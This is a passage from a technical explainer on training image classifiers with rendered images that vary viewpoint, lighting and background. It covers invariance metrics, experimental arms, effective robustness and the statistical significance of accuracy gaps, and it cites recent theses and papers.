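# Training image classifiers on rendered images with varied nuisance factors: effects on invariance and out-of-distribution accuracy

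## Nuisance factors, rendered images and distribution shift

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers learn from photographs, which usually show objects in typical conditions. A city bus, for example, appears upright, from the side or the front, on a road in daylight. A classifier trained on such pictures can label the side view correctly but mislabel a bus that is tipped over or seen from above. One proposed remedy is to generate the missing pictures with a renderer, which is software that produces images from 3D models, and add them to the training set. Given a 3D model of a bus, a renderer can show it from any angle, in any light and against any background. It is an open question whether training on these images makes the classifier depend less on angle, light and background, and a separate question whether it makes the classifier label more images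 correctly.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg, cites a 2019 study by Alcorn and colleagues in which rotating an object could raise the median failure rate of Inception-v3, a well-known classifier at the time, above 80%.

### Terms

A nuisance factor is a property of an image, such as viewpoint, lighting or background, that can change without changing the correct label. Which properties qualify depends on the task, so colour is a nuisance factor when the classes are buses and cars, but not when they are ripe and unripe tomatoes. When researchers render training images, they vary some nuisance factors (the varied factors) and leave the rest unchanged (the unvaried factors).

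A classifier is invariant to a factor if its predictions or its internal features stay the same when that factor changes. Prediction invariance is how often the classifier gives the same answer for one object as the factor changes. Representation invariance is how little the features change, where the features are the numbers the network computes from an image on the way to its answer. One can be high while the other is low, because a small change in the features may cross the boundary between two classes and a large one may not. High invariance also doesn't imply high accuracy, since a classifier that answered "bus" for every image would have perfect prediction invariance but misclassify every other kind of object.

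In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new images sampled from the same distribution as the training images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on images from a different distribution. It is hard to interpret unless the difference is specified, because overhead photographs, snow scenes and pencil sketches can all be OOD for the same classifier. Let X be an image and Y its label. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays fixed. For example, overhead views may become more common, but a bus seen from overhead still has the label "bus". Changes in nuisance factors are covariate shifts. Semantic shift, where test images show classes that were not in the training data, is a different problem.

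High in-distribution accuracy does not guarantee high out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Leinberger cites Teney and colleagues (2023), who found real datasets on which one rises as the other falls. A classifier can gain accuracy on in-distribution images by using a cue, such as a background texture, that accompanies a class only in the training set, but relying on that cue causes errors on other images.

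Tests of a classifier trained on varied images differ in how far they depart from the training data. Some use a held-out value, which is a setting that never appears in training, such as a desert background. Others use a held-out combination, which is a class and a setting that each appear in training but never together. For example, if the training images show buses on roads and camels in deserts, the test shows a bus in a desert.

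### From 3D model to labelled image

Leinberger's pipeline, built in the game engine Unreal Engine 5, is typical of how researchers make such images, though he used it for testing rather than training.

1. The user picks a 3D model. It is a mesh, a surface made of small polygons, and its category supplies the label. Leinberger took three meshes from each of 55 categories in ShapeNet, a large public collection, and matched them to classes of ImageNet, the standard photographic benchmark with 1,000 classes. The software rescales each object to fill at most 60% of the frame's height or width.
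2. The user places the camera and the lights. Here the camera positions were front, back, left, right and top, and the light was natural, dim, red, green, blue or yellow. The engine works out how that light bounces around the scene.
3. The user assigns a material. The object keeps its original surface or receives wood, titanium, glass, camouflage or a noise pattern over the same geometry.
4. The user adds a background, such as a living room, a basement, forest hills or a desert, and switches fog on or off.
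5. The software saves the image together with its settings. It waits for all textures to load, captures the frame, records every setting in a table and stores a mask that marks which pixels belong to the object. It then restores the scene, so that a red lamp from one picture does not linger in the next.

Rendered images can be saved with the settings that produced them, which a collection of photographs lacks. Two renders can show the same bus with only the light changed, so if the classifier's answer changes too, the light is responsible. Rendering takes little computing time. *PUG* (2023), which introduced a family of datasets rendered with Unreal Engine, reports that a 512 by 512 pixel image takes about one second on a single graphics processor, and that 64 processors can render some 200,000 images in about an hour. Suitable 3D models are scarcer than computing power, which limits the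 classes a dataset can cover.

Rendering can change the viewpoint and lighting of a scene, which ordinary data augmentation cannot do because it only edits the pixels of a finished photograph. A crop keeps part of the picture, and colour jitter shifts its hue and brightness. Neither can show the roof of a bus that was photographed from the side, or move a lamp so that the shadows fall differently.

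A text-to-image generator, a model that produces a picture from a written description, can try to show the bus from above, but its user can't set the details of the scene exactly. *PUG* notes that such generators may ignore parts of the description and may reproduce images from their own training data. Changing one word to alter the background can also change the bus, which makes it unclear which change affected the classifier's answer. Rendered images have exact settings, but they can differ from photographs in surface detail and light in ways that nobody chose. The loss of accuracy when a model trained on rendered images is tested on photographs is called the sim-to-real gap.

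### Domain randomisation

One way to narrow that gap is to make the renderer more realistic. Another is domain randomisation, which does not aim for realism but draws the factors at random from ranges so wide that real conditions may fall within them. The method comes from robotics. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to Jakobi, who proposed in 1997 to completely randomise the aspects of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomise those that do.

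The version that spread to computer vision comes from Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They hypothesized that with enough variability in simulation, the model would treat the real world as one more variation. Their network located objects rather than classifying them. It took a single camera image of a table and returned the coordinates of a cone, a cube or another simple solid.

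For every training image, the software randomly chose the positions of the objects, the number of distracting objects (up to ten), the number, position and shininess of the lights, and the textures of the objects, table, floor, surroundings and robot. Each texture was a flat colour, a gradient between two colours or a checkerboard, with no attempt at realism. Because the objects' colours were random, the network could rely only on shape and size.

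Tobin and colleagues then tested the network, which had trained on no real images of the task, on 480 webcam images of eight solids. The average error was about 1.5 cm, roughly a centimetre more than the 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. The error ranged from 0.6 cm for a hexagonal prism among distractors to 3.2 cm for a partly hidden tetrahedron. With enough different textures, the network did not need pretraining on photographs.

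The result is weaker evidence about viewpoint than about texture, because the simulated camera moved only within a 10 by 5 by 10 cm box around a position chosen to match the real camera's, and the real camera never moved. The experiment did not test a change in viewpoint as large as looking at the bus from above.

### What could improve, and where

Suppose someone adds renders of vehicles from all angles to a training set of photographs. Three things could follow, and they need separate tests.

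The classifier may give the same prediction more often as the camera circles a rendered bus that was not in training. This gain in invariance on rendered images is the easiest to obtain, because the same software produces the test images and the new training images.

A classifier trained on renders with varied viewpoints may also label more real buses correctly when they are photographed from odd angles. Testing this changes the viewpoint along with everything else that differs between renders and photographs. A classifier that learned to handle viewpoint through some peculiarity of the renderer would do well on renders but be no more accurate on these photographs.

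Photographs can also differ in factors that were not varied in training, such as the weather or the style of the picture. Spill-over is a change in robustness to one of these factors caused by training on images that vary a different one. It can increase or reduce robustness. Leinberger, citing Idrissi and colleagues (2022), warns that colour jitter, an ordinary augmentation, can make a model more robust to colour but less robust to pose.

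### How invariant current models are

All of this still matters because training on many photographs has not made recent large models invariant, at least to viewpoint and material.

Leinberger's thesis, from August 2026, tested existing models without training them on renders. The models include ResNet-50, an older convolutional network trained on labelled photographs; CLIP, which learns from images paired with text; and DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels. For models without a classifier, he labelled each render by a vote among the ImageNet photographs with the most similar features. With this method, DINOv2-L, the large version of DINOv2, correctly labelled 81.1% of ImageNet photographs and 38.6% of the renders.

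Changing one factor at a time gave the following gaps, in percentage points, between the best and the worst setting of each factor.

| Factor | Settings | DINOv2-L | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 5 | 25.6 | 16.7 |
| Material | 6 | 21.3 | 15.6 |
| Background | 6 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Lighting | 6 | 4.4 | 11.3 |
| Fog | 2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

In the breakdown by camera position, every model was least accurate on the view from above. DINOv2-L fell from 43.8% at the front to 18.1%, and ResNet-50 from 18.6% to 1.9%. Among materials, glass reduced DINOv2-L's accuracy the most and wood hardly reduced it. Background and lighting affected ResNet-50 far more than DINOv2-L, and ResNet-50's accuracy dropped to 7.5% in the living room. Each setting has only 160 images, so the small effects at the bottom of the table deserve little weight. For example, the fog effect for DINOv2-L is an improvement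 of three images.

These figures have several limitations. Even in the control condition, with the front view, the original material and a plain background, DINOv2-L reached only 43.8%. Most of the fall from 81.1% therefore happened before any factor varied, and it reflects the look of the renders, the quality of the meshes and the matching of labels (the three cans have ImageNet's label for a soda bottle). In the extreme case of buses, the models chose the right broad category 2.4% of the time, averaged over all models and settings, so the thesis cannot show a bus that is recognised from the side but not from above. Accuracy gaps also do not measure prediction invariance, because two settings can have equal accuracy with different objects correct in each.

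A second set of renders gave every object a uniform plastic surface in one of nine colours. DINOv2-L's accuracy varied by only 2.1 points across the colours. Leinberger reports a drop of about 17 points from the original surfaces to plastic and attributes it to the loss of texture. His breakdown by viewpoint casts doubt on that explanation, because from the front DINOv2-L scored 43.8% with original surfaces in the first dataset and 45.2% averaged over the colours in the second. Part of the drop may come from the different mixtures of viewpoints in the two datasets.

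The thesis also treats DINOv2's features as highly stable under camera changes because they have a low "equivariance score". The score, which follows a method in *PUG*, compares the directions in which different objects' features move when the camera moves, but ignores how far they move. Features that moved a long way, but in a different direction for each object, would also score near zero. The low score therefore does not show that the features are invariant, and it is consistent with the 26-point loss of accuracy.

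Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, measured how far a model's features move when the camera shifts slightly. They averaged this distance for each view of an object and labeled the 3% of views with the largest averages as unstable. They tested nine models, including CLIP and DINOv2, on 8,200 rendered household objects with 72 views each and on a large collection of real objects that people had filmed by walking around them.

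The unstable views fell into two groups. In accidental views, the camera lines up with the object in a way that hides its shape, as when a painting appears edge-on. The others, which the authors call OOD, are merely rare; in one, a mattress was mistaken for a computer. CLIP, choosing among category names without further training, correctly labelled 78.6% of stable views of the real objects, 68.5% of rare views and 48.4% of accidental views. For the rendered objects, the correct name was among its top five guesses for 68.7% of stable views, 42.6% of rare views and 3.0% of accidental views.

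Training a simple classifier on the features closed some of these gaps. With SigLip, a relative of CLIP, accuracy on the real objects was 99.9% for stable views and 99.1% for rare ones, so a classifier can still be accurate at a sensitive viewpoint. With DINOv2, accuracy still fell from 98.9% to 84.0%.

An image of a painting seen edge-on may not contain the information needed to identify it, and training on other angles would not add it. Complete invariance to viewpoint is therefore the wrong target. More examples could plausibly help with rare views, where the object's shape is visible, but the nine models were mostly unstable on different rare views. The overlap between their sets of rare unstable views averaged 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 for accidental views such as the edge-on painting. Extra angles chosen to improve one model may therefore leave out the views on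 which another is unstable.

Ordinary benchmark scores are a poor guide to these weaknesses, which is partly why *PUG* introduced PUG: ImageNet in 2023. This rendered test set varies the pose, background, size, texture and lighting of objects from ImageNet classes. When Leinberger ran newer models on it, DINOv2-L led a version of ResNet-50 by 28 points (52.7% against 24.4%), compared with under 4 points on ImageNet photographs (81.1% against 77.5%). Changing a single factor can also reverse the order of two models. The large CLIP model, fine-tuned on ImageNet, beat DINOv2-L by 6 points on photographs. In Leinberger's own renders, it nearly matched DINOv2-L on objects with their original surfaces and fell 13 points behind when the objects were camouflaged.

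## Measuring invariance and designing a fair comparison

Leinberger compared models that were already trained, but testing whether varied renders make a classifier more invariant requires training several versions of one classifier on different images and measuring the invariance of each. There are at least four ways to measure it, which can give different results for the same classifier, and none of them replaces measuring accuracy.

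### Agreement and accuracy

The most direct measure of prediction invariance is a count. Render each object at several settings of one factor, say four camera positions, and write ŷ(o, v) for the classifier's answer on object o at setting v. Then take the settings two at a time:

Agreement = share of pairs (v, v′) with ŷ(o, v) = ŷ(o, v′), averaged over objects

Four positions give six pairs per object. A stricter version requires the same answer at every setting. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) applied it to a coffee mug in *3DB*, a software framework for testing classifiers on rendered scenes. They rendered the mug filled with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, from viewpoints that showed the inside. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, gave the same answer for all the mixtures at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. The strict count falls as the number of settings grows,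 so percentages from studies that tried different numbers of settings can't be compared.

Agreement takes no account of the correct label. The second measure does. It is the accuracy lost in moving from a canonical setting v₀, such as the front view, to another setting v:

Drop(v) = Acc(v₀) − Acc(v)

Like Leinberger's accuracy gaps, the drop can hide changes in the classifier's answers, because it may get different objects right at each setting. The drop also depends on the starting accuracy. When Leclerc and colleagues rendered a mug in an easy pose on a white background, ResNet-18 recognised it 13.4% of the time, compared with 42% for ImageNet's photographs of mugs, so a harder viewpoint could lower accuracy by at most 13.4 percentage points. Measuring the drop one factor at a time also misses cases where two factors are harmful only in combination. ResNet-18 was generally accurate on a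 rendered orange at double zoom, but failed at that zoom against one well-lit mountain background.

A model can be more consistent across views than another model but less accurate. For example, two models might each classify ten objects, with four views per object. If Model A misclassifies one view of every object, its accuracy is 75%, but it never gives the same answer for all four views of an object. If Model B always gives the same answer for all four views but is right about only six of the objects, its accuracy is 60%.

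| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over the 40 images | 75% | 60% |
| Pairwise agreement on correctness | 50% | 100% |
| Objects right from every view | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Objects right by majority vote of the views | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Two views agree here if the model classifies both correctly or both incorrectly, even if the two wrong answers differ. For each object, model A's three correctly classified views form three agreeing pairs, and each forms a disagreeing pair with the misclassified view, so three of the six pairs agree.

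Model A is better for a robot that can look at an object from all four sides and take a vote, and for a fixed camera that gets one look from an unpredictable angle. Model B is better only where misclassifying even one view of an object does serious damage. The accuracy drop isn't enough to choose between them either, because it can vary widely while model A's agreement stays at 50%. If all of model A's errors fall on the view from above, its accuracy goes from 100% at the front to zero at the top. If they are spread as evenly as possible over the four views, accuracy is 70% or 80% at each view and the largest drop is 10 points.

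Agreement can also rise just because a classifier has improved overall. Suppose more training, on images of any kind, leaves model A with one bad view on only two of the ten objects. Its accuracy is now 95% and its agreement 90%. Agreement has risen 40 points, but that isn't evidence that varying the viewpoint caused the gain. Studies therefore need to report invariance and accuracy together, and to compare classifiers whose training sets differ only in nuisance variation.

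### Distances between features

The third measure looks at the features instead of the answer. Let f(x) be the features of an image x, and x′ the same object after a change in the factor. The distance d between f(x) and f(x′) means little by itself, because one network may place all its images close together and another may spread them out. Dividing by b, the typical distance between different objects, puts networks on a common scale:

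Relative distance = d(f(x), f(x′)) / b

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, turned this into a score by subtracting it from one:

Invariance = (b − d(f(x), f(x′))) / b

A score of 1 means the features did not move, and a score of 0 means they moved as far as the distance between the features of two random images. If a change in lighting moves the features by 0.1, the score is 0.875 in a network where different objects lie 0.8 apart, but 0.5 in a network where they lie 0.2 apart. The study used cosine distance for d, which compares the directions of two feature vectors and ignores their lengths. To compute b, it also transformed one of the two random images, because a strong transformation may shift the features of every image.

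Like any measure of representation invariance, the score does not account for the classifier's decision boundaries. Two random ImageNet pictures usually show very different things, such as a bus and a teapot, so a shift that is small relative to the distance between two such pictures may still change the prediction from school bus to minibus.

Bouchacourt and colleagues used the score to investigate how the training data, augmentation and architecture contribute to invariance. They tested ResNet-18, which applies the same convolutional filters at every position and so is often expected to tolerate shifts, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and has less of that tolerance built in. They measured each network untrained, trained on ImageNet without augmentation, and trained with random crops and horizontal flips. They edited flat images directly, without a 3D scene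 or renderer, applying shifts, zooms, rotations, shears and changes of appearance such as brightness at increasing strengths.

Training made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in appearance. It did not change average invariance to zoom, and it reduced invariance to rotation and shear. Augmentation added a little invariance to shifts and hardly any to zoom. Architecture had little effect, though the transformer was, unexpectedly, slightly more invariant to shifts than the convolutional network, even before training.

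A second analysis looked for transformations that make one picture of a class resemble another of the same class, on the theory that the class naturally varies in these ways. The best transformation differed from class to class, and 78% of the best ones changed appearance rather than geometry. Training had mostly raised invariance to transformations that ranked high in this search. The study concludes that invariance comes mainly from the data and that networks become invariant to what varies in the data.

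That conclusion is encouraging for anyone who wants to add variation with a renderer, but the evidence for it is indirect. The study compared trained networks with untrained ones, and training introduces labels and optimisation as well as images. A more direct test would train the same network on two datasets that differ by a known amount of variation, which a renderer makes possible.

Accuracy and invariance should be measured separately, because one may not predict the other. Random resized crops, the standard augmentation, raised ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy from 63.5% to 70.1% but changed invariance only slightly. The crops also lowered accuracy on about 12% of classes, some by as much as 22 points, so a comparison of training sets should report accuracy by class as well as on average.

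### Reading the factor out of the features

The fourth measure asks how much the features reveal about the factor. Wei, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Nuisance-Label Supervision*, defined a version of it for a model that recognises human actions in video. They froze the trained model's features, attached a second classifier (a probe) and trained only the probe, whose task was to name the value of a nuisance factor, such as which camera position the clip was filmed from. The "dependency degree" compares the probe's precision with the precision of a random guess:

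Dependency degree = log(probe precision / chance)

The rendered clips used 240 camera positions, so chance was about 0.42%. A probe that named the position correctly 42% of the time would be right 100 times as often as chance, giving a dependency degree of 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. A score of zero means the probe did no better than guessing. The highest possible score is log(1/chance), which is 5.5 for 240 camera positions and 6.9 for 1,000 backgrounds, so a higher score for background than for viewpoint may only mean that there were more backgrounds.

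Wei and colleagues wanted a training method that removes information about a nuisance factor from a classifier's features, reasoning that the classifier can't rely on the factor without that information. This is correct, but a classifier can also ignore information its features do contain, so a high dependency degree doesn't show that it depends on the factor, despite the measure's name. Suppose an image has just two features, s for shape and c for camera position, and the final layer computes its score as 1·s + 0·c. A probe can read the camera position perfectly from c, so the dependency degree is at its maximum, but moving the camera never changes the classifier's answer.

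A real network such as ResNet-50 describes each image with 2,048 features. If its final layer distinguishes ten classes, the ranking of the classes depends on at most nine independent directions among those features. The features can carry any amount of information about the camera in the other directions, of which there are at least 2,039, without affecting the ranking.

A probe can mislead in two other ways. If most of the buses in the test set stand on roads, a probe can predict "road" more often than chance from features that encode only "bus". Rendering every class equally often against every background removes that problem. A probe that does no better than chance may also be too simple to find information that the features contain. Probing can show what information a network has kept, but testing whether the classifier uses a factor requires changing that factor and checking whether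 the answer changes, which is what agreement measures.

### Training sets that isolate variation

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 photographs of vehicles, adds 10,000 renders from all angles, and finds that accuracy rises. The cause may be the varied angles, the new vehicle designs among the 3D models, or the doubled size of the training set. Comparing five training sets, called arms as in a medical trial, helps to separate these explanations.

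- **Photographs only.** The 10,000 photographs.
- **Unvaried renders.** The photographs plus 10,000 renders in which the camera stays in front.
- **Varied renders.** The photographs plus 10,000 renders of the same 3D models from all angles.
- **Extra photographs.** The original photographs plus 10,000 more.
- **Ordinary augmentation.** The original photographs with random crops, flips and colour jitter.

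The difference in results between varied and unvaried renders measures the effect of the variation. Comparing unvaried renders with photographs alone shows the effect of the renders when the factor of interest stays fixed, which could be harmful if their surfaces look artificial. The extra photographs test whether the same number of ordinary pictures would have worked as well, and the augmentation arm tests whether a renderer was needed.

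A hundred 3D models, all rendered from the front in one light and against one background, yield only a hundred different images, so the unvaried arm would contain each image a hundred times. It is better to vary light and background in both rendered arms and fix the camera in only one. All arms should also receive the same number of training updates. If they instead make the same number of passes through their data, the arms with larger training sets get twice as many updates as the arm trained on photographs alone. If the researcher tunes the learning rate for the varied arm, it should be tuned for the others too.

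*SynGallery* (Bartkowiak, Markil and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design, although its task was retrieval and not classification. The goal was to match a museum visitor's photograph of a painting to the right picture in the Metropolitan Museum of Art's catalogue. Catalogue photographs are clean and frontal, whereas visitors photograph paintings at an angle, under gallery lights and often through glass. The researchers placed each of 4,898 catalogue pictures on the wall of a rendered gallery and viewed it from five angles, up to 60 degrees to either side. They randomised the lights, walls, frame and glass but kept the painting itself unchanged.

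A network trained only on 12,403 renders scored 73.47 out of 100, and one trained only on the same number of studio photographs scored 67.18. The score rewards correct matches and penalises errors made with high confidence. Cutting the five angles to a single frontal view, which makes the set much like the unvaried arm above, removed most of the improvement. Realism did not account for the improvement, since simulated blur, sensor noise and compression all lowered the score, and in DINOv3's feature space, the renders were no closer to visitors' photographs than the studio photographs were.

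This is fairly direct evidence that variation in view can help more than ordinary photographs of the same objects. But the photographs in the comparison were studio pictures. No model was trained on extra photographs taken by visitors, which would have been a harder comparison. In another test, Bartkowiak and colleagues added all 24,490 renders to the museum's 397,121 catalogue photographs and raised the score on a harder version of the task from 35.97 to 38.48. That test changed both the number of images and their variety, so it can't separate the two effects.

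### The case for extra photographs

Studies can easily omit the extra-photographs arm, because adding photographs seems to defeat the purpose of making images artificially. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) shows what a comparison can miss without this arm. The study used images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, rather than renders. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images. Earlier work had compared generated images of the target classes with general photographs, so it could not separate the effect of using generated images from the effect of targeting those classes. Geng and colleagues instead compared the generated images with photographs of the target classes that they found in LAION-2B.

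They fine-tuned CLIP on either generated images or retrieved photographs and tested it on photographs from five benchmarks. The generated images did best on FGVC-Aircraft, whose classes are models of aeroplane. A simple classifier trained on the original CLIP's features was right 64.9% of the time. Accuracy rose to 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images and to 82.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 retrieved photographs. The 3.8-point gain from generated images is small next to the 17.8-point gain from retrieved photographs, but it would have looked respectable without that comparison.

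Adding more generated images narrowed the gap slowly. It took 500,000 of them to match 15,000 retrieved photographs, and even then CLIP was much less accurate at naming aircraft without the extra classifier (28.9% against 39.5%). Adding generated images to the full set of retrieved photographs lowered accuracy. At equal numbers, retrieved photographs matched or beat generated images on all five benchmarks. This is more striking because CLIP had already been trained on LAION-2B, the collection the photographs were retrieved from.

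Geng and colleagues traced part of the deficit to blur and other small artefacts, and part to wrong details, such as an Airbus A320 with the wrong number of engines. To separate the two causes, they ran retrieved photographs through Stable Diffusion, which added its artefacts but mostly kept the content. Any amount of processing reduced accuracy on the aircraft task. Moderately processed photographs were still better training data than images generated from scratch, so both causes contributed.

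The study argues that a generator trained on LAION-2B can't contain more information about the world than LAION-2B does. This argument doesn't apply to renders, because a 3D model of an aeroplane may come from measurements or engineering drawings that were never in any collection of photographs. A good mesh also has the right number of engines from every side. The study's practical argument does apply to renders. If more photographs of the classes are available, renders have to be better than those photographs, not just better than adding no images. The study measured accuracy on standard test photographs and left robustness to future work. Photographs retrieved by class name will probably show objects from the usual angles, so the case for renders is strongest on unusual ones.

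Later work, all of it on generators rather than renderers, has not settled the dispute. Better generators alone have not closed the gap. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers entirely on images from thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025, then tested them on photographs of 200 ImageNet classes. When the prompt was just the class name, newer generators tended to produce worse training data, even though their images looked better and followed the prompts more closely. The researchers attribute this to newer models producing a narrow range of attractive images. Detailed captions helped. The experiment did not include training on retrieved images, but its results fit the view that variety matters more than visual polish.

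Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Objects*, obtained a more favourable result by controlling variety. They fine-tuned a generator on five photographs per class, with a description of background and pose extracted from each. They then generated 100 images per class with backgrounds and poses drawn from the whole dataset, so that neither was tied to a particular class. On three of four benchmarks, CLIP trained on the five photographs plus the generated images beat CLIP trained on ten photographs per class (75.8% against 74.6% on bird species, for example). On the fourth, pet breeds, ten photographs were slightly better. Generated images can therefore be worth more than a few extra photographs. But the comparison was between 100 generated images and five photographs, so it concerns the cost of obtaining images and doesn't contradict Geng and colleagues' finding about equal numbers.

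Generated images may also do better on tests that Geng and colleagues did not run. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on generated images beat classifiers trained on real ones by up to 15% on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which consist of artworks, cartoons, sketches and similar images. The generator may have been trained on many drawings, in which case training the classifier on retrieved drawings might work just as well.

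### Why renders are not enough for testing

Comparing the arms on rendered test images is unsafe because a low error on renders may not mean a low error on real images. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) considers a two-class classifier trained on synthetic images. It shows that a low error on synthetic images guarantees a low error on real ones if the synthetic images cover, densely enough, every region where real images occur. The guarantee does not hold if some real images fall outside the covered regions.

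The proof constructs a classifier that gives the best answer wherever synthetic images lie and the opposite answer everywhere else. Nothing computed from synthetic images, however many, can distinguish it from a good classifier. This is true even if the synthetic and real images are very close by a standard measure of distance between distributions. A guarantee is possible only if the classifier's output can't change abruptly between neighbouring images, and it then depends on how many real images lie near a synthetic one.

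Using 32,200 images that four generators made as counterparts to ImageNet photographs, Odunlami and colleagues found a classifier that erred on at most 0.5% of the generated images but 99.25% of the real ones. They searched for this classifier deliberately, and ordinary training doesn't lead to it. Across a range of normally trained networks, errors on generated and real images were positively correlated. Accuracy on artificial images is therefore some evidence about accuracy on photographs, but a gain on renders has to be confirmed on photographs before anyone relies on it. The need for confirmation is fairly strong if the renders form their own cluster, as the gallery renders did in DINOv3's features.

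Leclerc and colleagues tested whether a classifier's results on renders carry over to photographs of real scenes. They used a 3D model of a real studio room and objects for which they had, or could scan, 3D models. For each object they chose ten rendered scenes, five that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five it had misclassified. They then rebuilt each scene in the room, using a phone application to line up the object with the render, and photographed it. ResNet-18 was right on both the render and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases.

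Half the scenes were deliberately chosen to be failures, so agreement by chance would be about 50%, and 85% is well above that. Agreement was better for objects with simple surfaces, such as a bowl and a sandal, than for metal ones, such as a hammer and a drill, even though the researchers had adjusted the materials by hand. The photographs came from one room with a matching 3D model, which is a more favourable situation than most. ResNet-18 was trained only on photographs, so the 85% may not hold for a classifier that has trained on renders and learned the renderer's peculiarities.

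### Effective robustness

Photographs bring a difficulty of their own. Classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary photographs are usually more accurate on unusual ones too. If varied renders raise accuracy on photographs taken from overhead, the cause may be a general improvement that has nothing to do with viewpoint. Effective robustness is the part of OOD accuracy that in-distribution accuracy does not predict:

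Effective robustness = Acc(OOD) − β(Acc(ID))

Here ID stands for in-distribution, and β is a curve fitted to many ordinary classifiers. It maps a classifier's ID accuracy to the OOD accuracy typical at that level.

Suppose the curve predicts 60% accuracy on overhead photographs for classifiers that are 80% accurate in distribution, and 65% for those that are 84% accurate. The classifier trained only on photographs matches the curve, with 80% in distribution and 60% on overhead photographs. Adding varied renders to its training set raises these to 84% and 64%. Its overhead accuracy has improved, but its effective robustness is −1 point, because classifiers that reach 84% in other ways would be expected to score 65%.

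Effective robustness can also make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose training on a second mixture of renders lowers in-distribution accuracy to 76%, at which the curve predicts 55% accuracy on the overhead photographs. If this classifier scores 58% on them, its effective robustness is +3 points, but the classifier trained without renders scores 64% and is the better choice for recognising buses from overhead. A fair comparison therefore has to report in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy alongside effective robustness.

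The curve applies to only one pair of test sets, and its quality depends on the classifiers used to fit it. On datasets like those of Teney and colleagues, where OOD accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises, a curve taken from elsewhere would give meaningless results. For a model such as CLIP, trained on a vast range of web images, it isn't clear which test set counts as in-distribution. The benchmark OOD-CV groups test photographs by what is unusual in them, so the figure can be computed separately for viewpoint, background and other factors.

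### How large a difference has to be

Test sets of unusual photographs tend to be small, and a small set can produce a difference between two arms by luck. The calculation is short. Test both classifiers on the same n photographs. Score a photograph +1 if only the first classifier is right, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. The average score is the gap in accuracy, g. If the two differ in correctness on a fraction q of the photographs, then

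Standard error of the gap = √((q − g²) / n)

With 500 photographs, q = 15%, and a gap small enough to ignore in the formula, the standard error is √(0.15 / 500), or about 1.7 percentage points. The classifiers differ on 75 photographs. If the first is right on 42 of those and the second on 33, the gap is 1.8 points, roughly one standard error, and chance alone would often produce a gap that large. The split would have to be about 46 to 29, a gap of 3.4 points, to reach the usual threshold of two standard errors. Halving the standard error would take 2,000 photographs.

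The error is this low because both classifiers are tested on the same photographs. If two classifiers with 80% accuracy were each tested on a separate set of 500 photographs, the standard error of the gap would be 2.5 points. For the gallery study's 148 photographs taken by visitors, with the same 15% of results differing, it would be 3.2 points, so the renders' lead over the studio photographs is about two standard errors. This is only a rough estimate because the study's score isn't plain accuracy.

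The formula assumes that the photographs are independent. Fifty views of each of ten buses also make 500 images, but if one bus has an odd shape, a classifier may fail on all fifty views of it. The number of buses then limits the precision more than the number of images does, so the standard error should come from resampling whole objects. The formula also leaves out variation between training runs. Training the same arm from two different random starting points gives two different classifiers, so each arm needs several runs. Geng and colleagues used at least three for each training set size.

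## Choosing which factors to vary

The comparison above varied the camera angle, but a renderer can vary many other factors. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues, 2026) describes a renderer for industrial parts with about twenty settings, including the height of the camera, the colour of the lights and the number of distracting objects. Varying all of them can waste images or reduce accuracy. To choose among them, a researcher can find where the current model fails, check that changing a factor does not change the correct label, and set a range that covers the conditions in which people will use the classifier.

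### Finding where the model fails

The accuracy drop, measured here from the best setting v₀, shows which settings a model handles badly. It is not enough to rank the factors, because some settings are rare in practice. Let P(v) be the share of images in use that have setting v. If training brought every setting up to the accuracy at v₀, average accuracy would rise by

Possible gain = Σ P(v) × [Acc(v₀) − Acc(v)]

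In Leinberger's renders, DINOv2-L was about 26 points less accurate on objects viewed from above than on objects viewed from the front. If 2% of the photographs it classifies in deployment are taken from above, closing that gap completely would add about half a point to its average accuracy. For a drone that photographs everything from above, closing the gap could add the full 26 points.

Which factors are worth varying also depends on the model, because varying a factor that the model is already invariant to brings little improvement. Lighting affected DINOv2-L much less than ResNet-50, so renders in varied light would probably help DINOv2-L less.

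A model may fail on renders for reasons unrelated to the factor being tested, so it helps to repeat the diagnosis on photographs sorted by condition. Araya-Martinez and colleagues built such a test set for object detection, in which a model must both locate and name each object in an image. Their 508 photographs of 32 kinds of industrial part fall into four groups: 101 under studio lighting, 67 in direct sunlight, 100 on five different surfaces and 240 from a camera on a robot. A detector that does well on the studio photographs but badly on the sunlit ones probably needs more varied lighting in its training images.

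The groups also differ in how crowded the photographs are. In the studio group, 64 of the 101 photographs show a single part, whereas every photograph in the surfaces group shows all 32 kinds at once. A low score on the surfaces group could therefore come from crowding rather than the surfaces. Comparing only the crowded photographs in each group would remove that problem.

### Factors that carry the label

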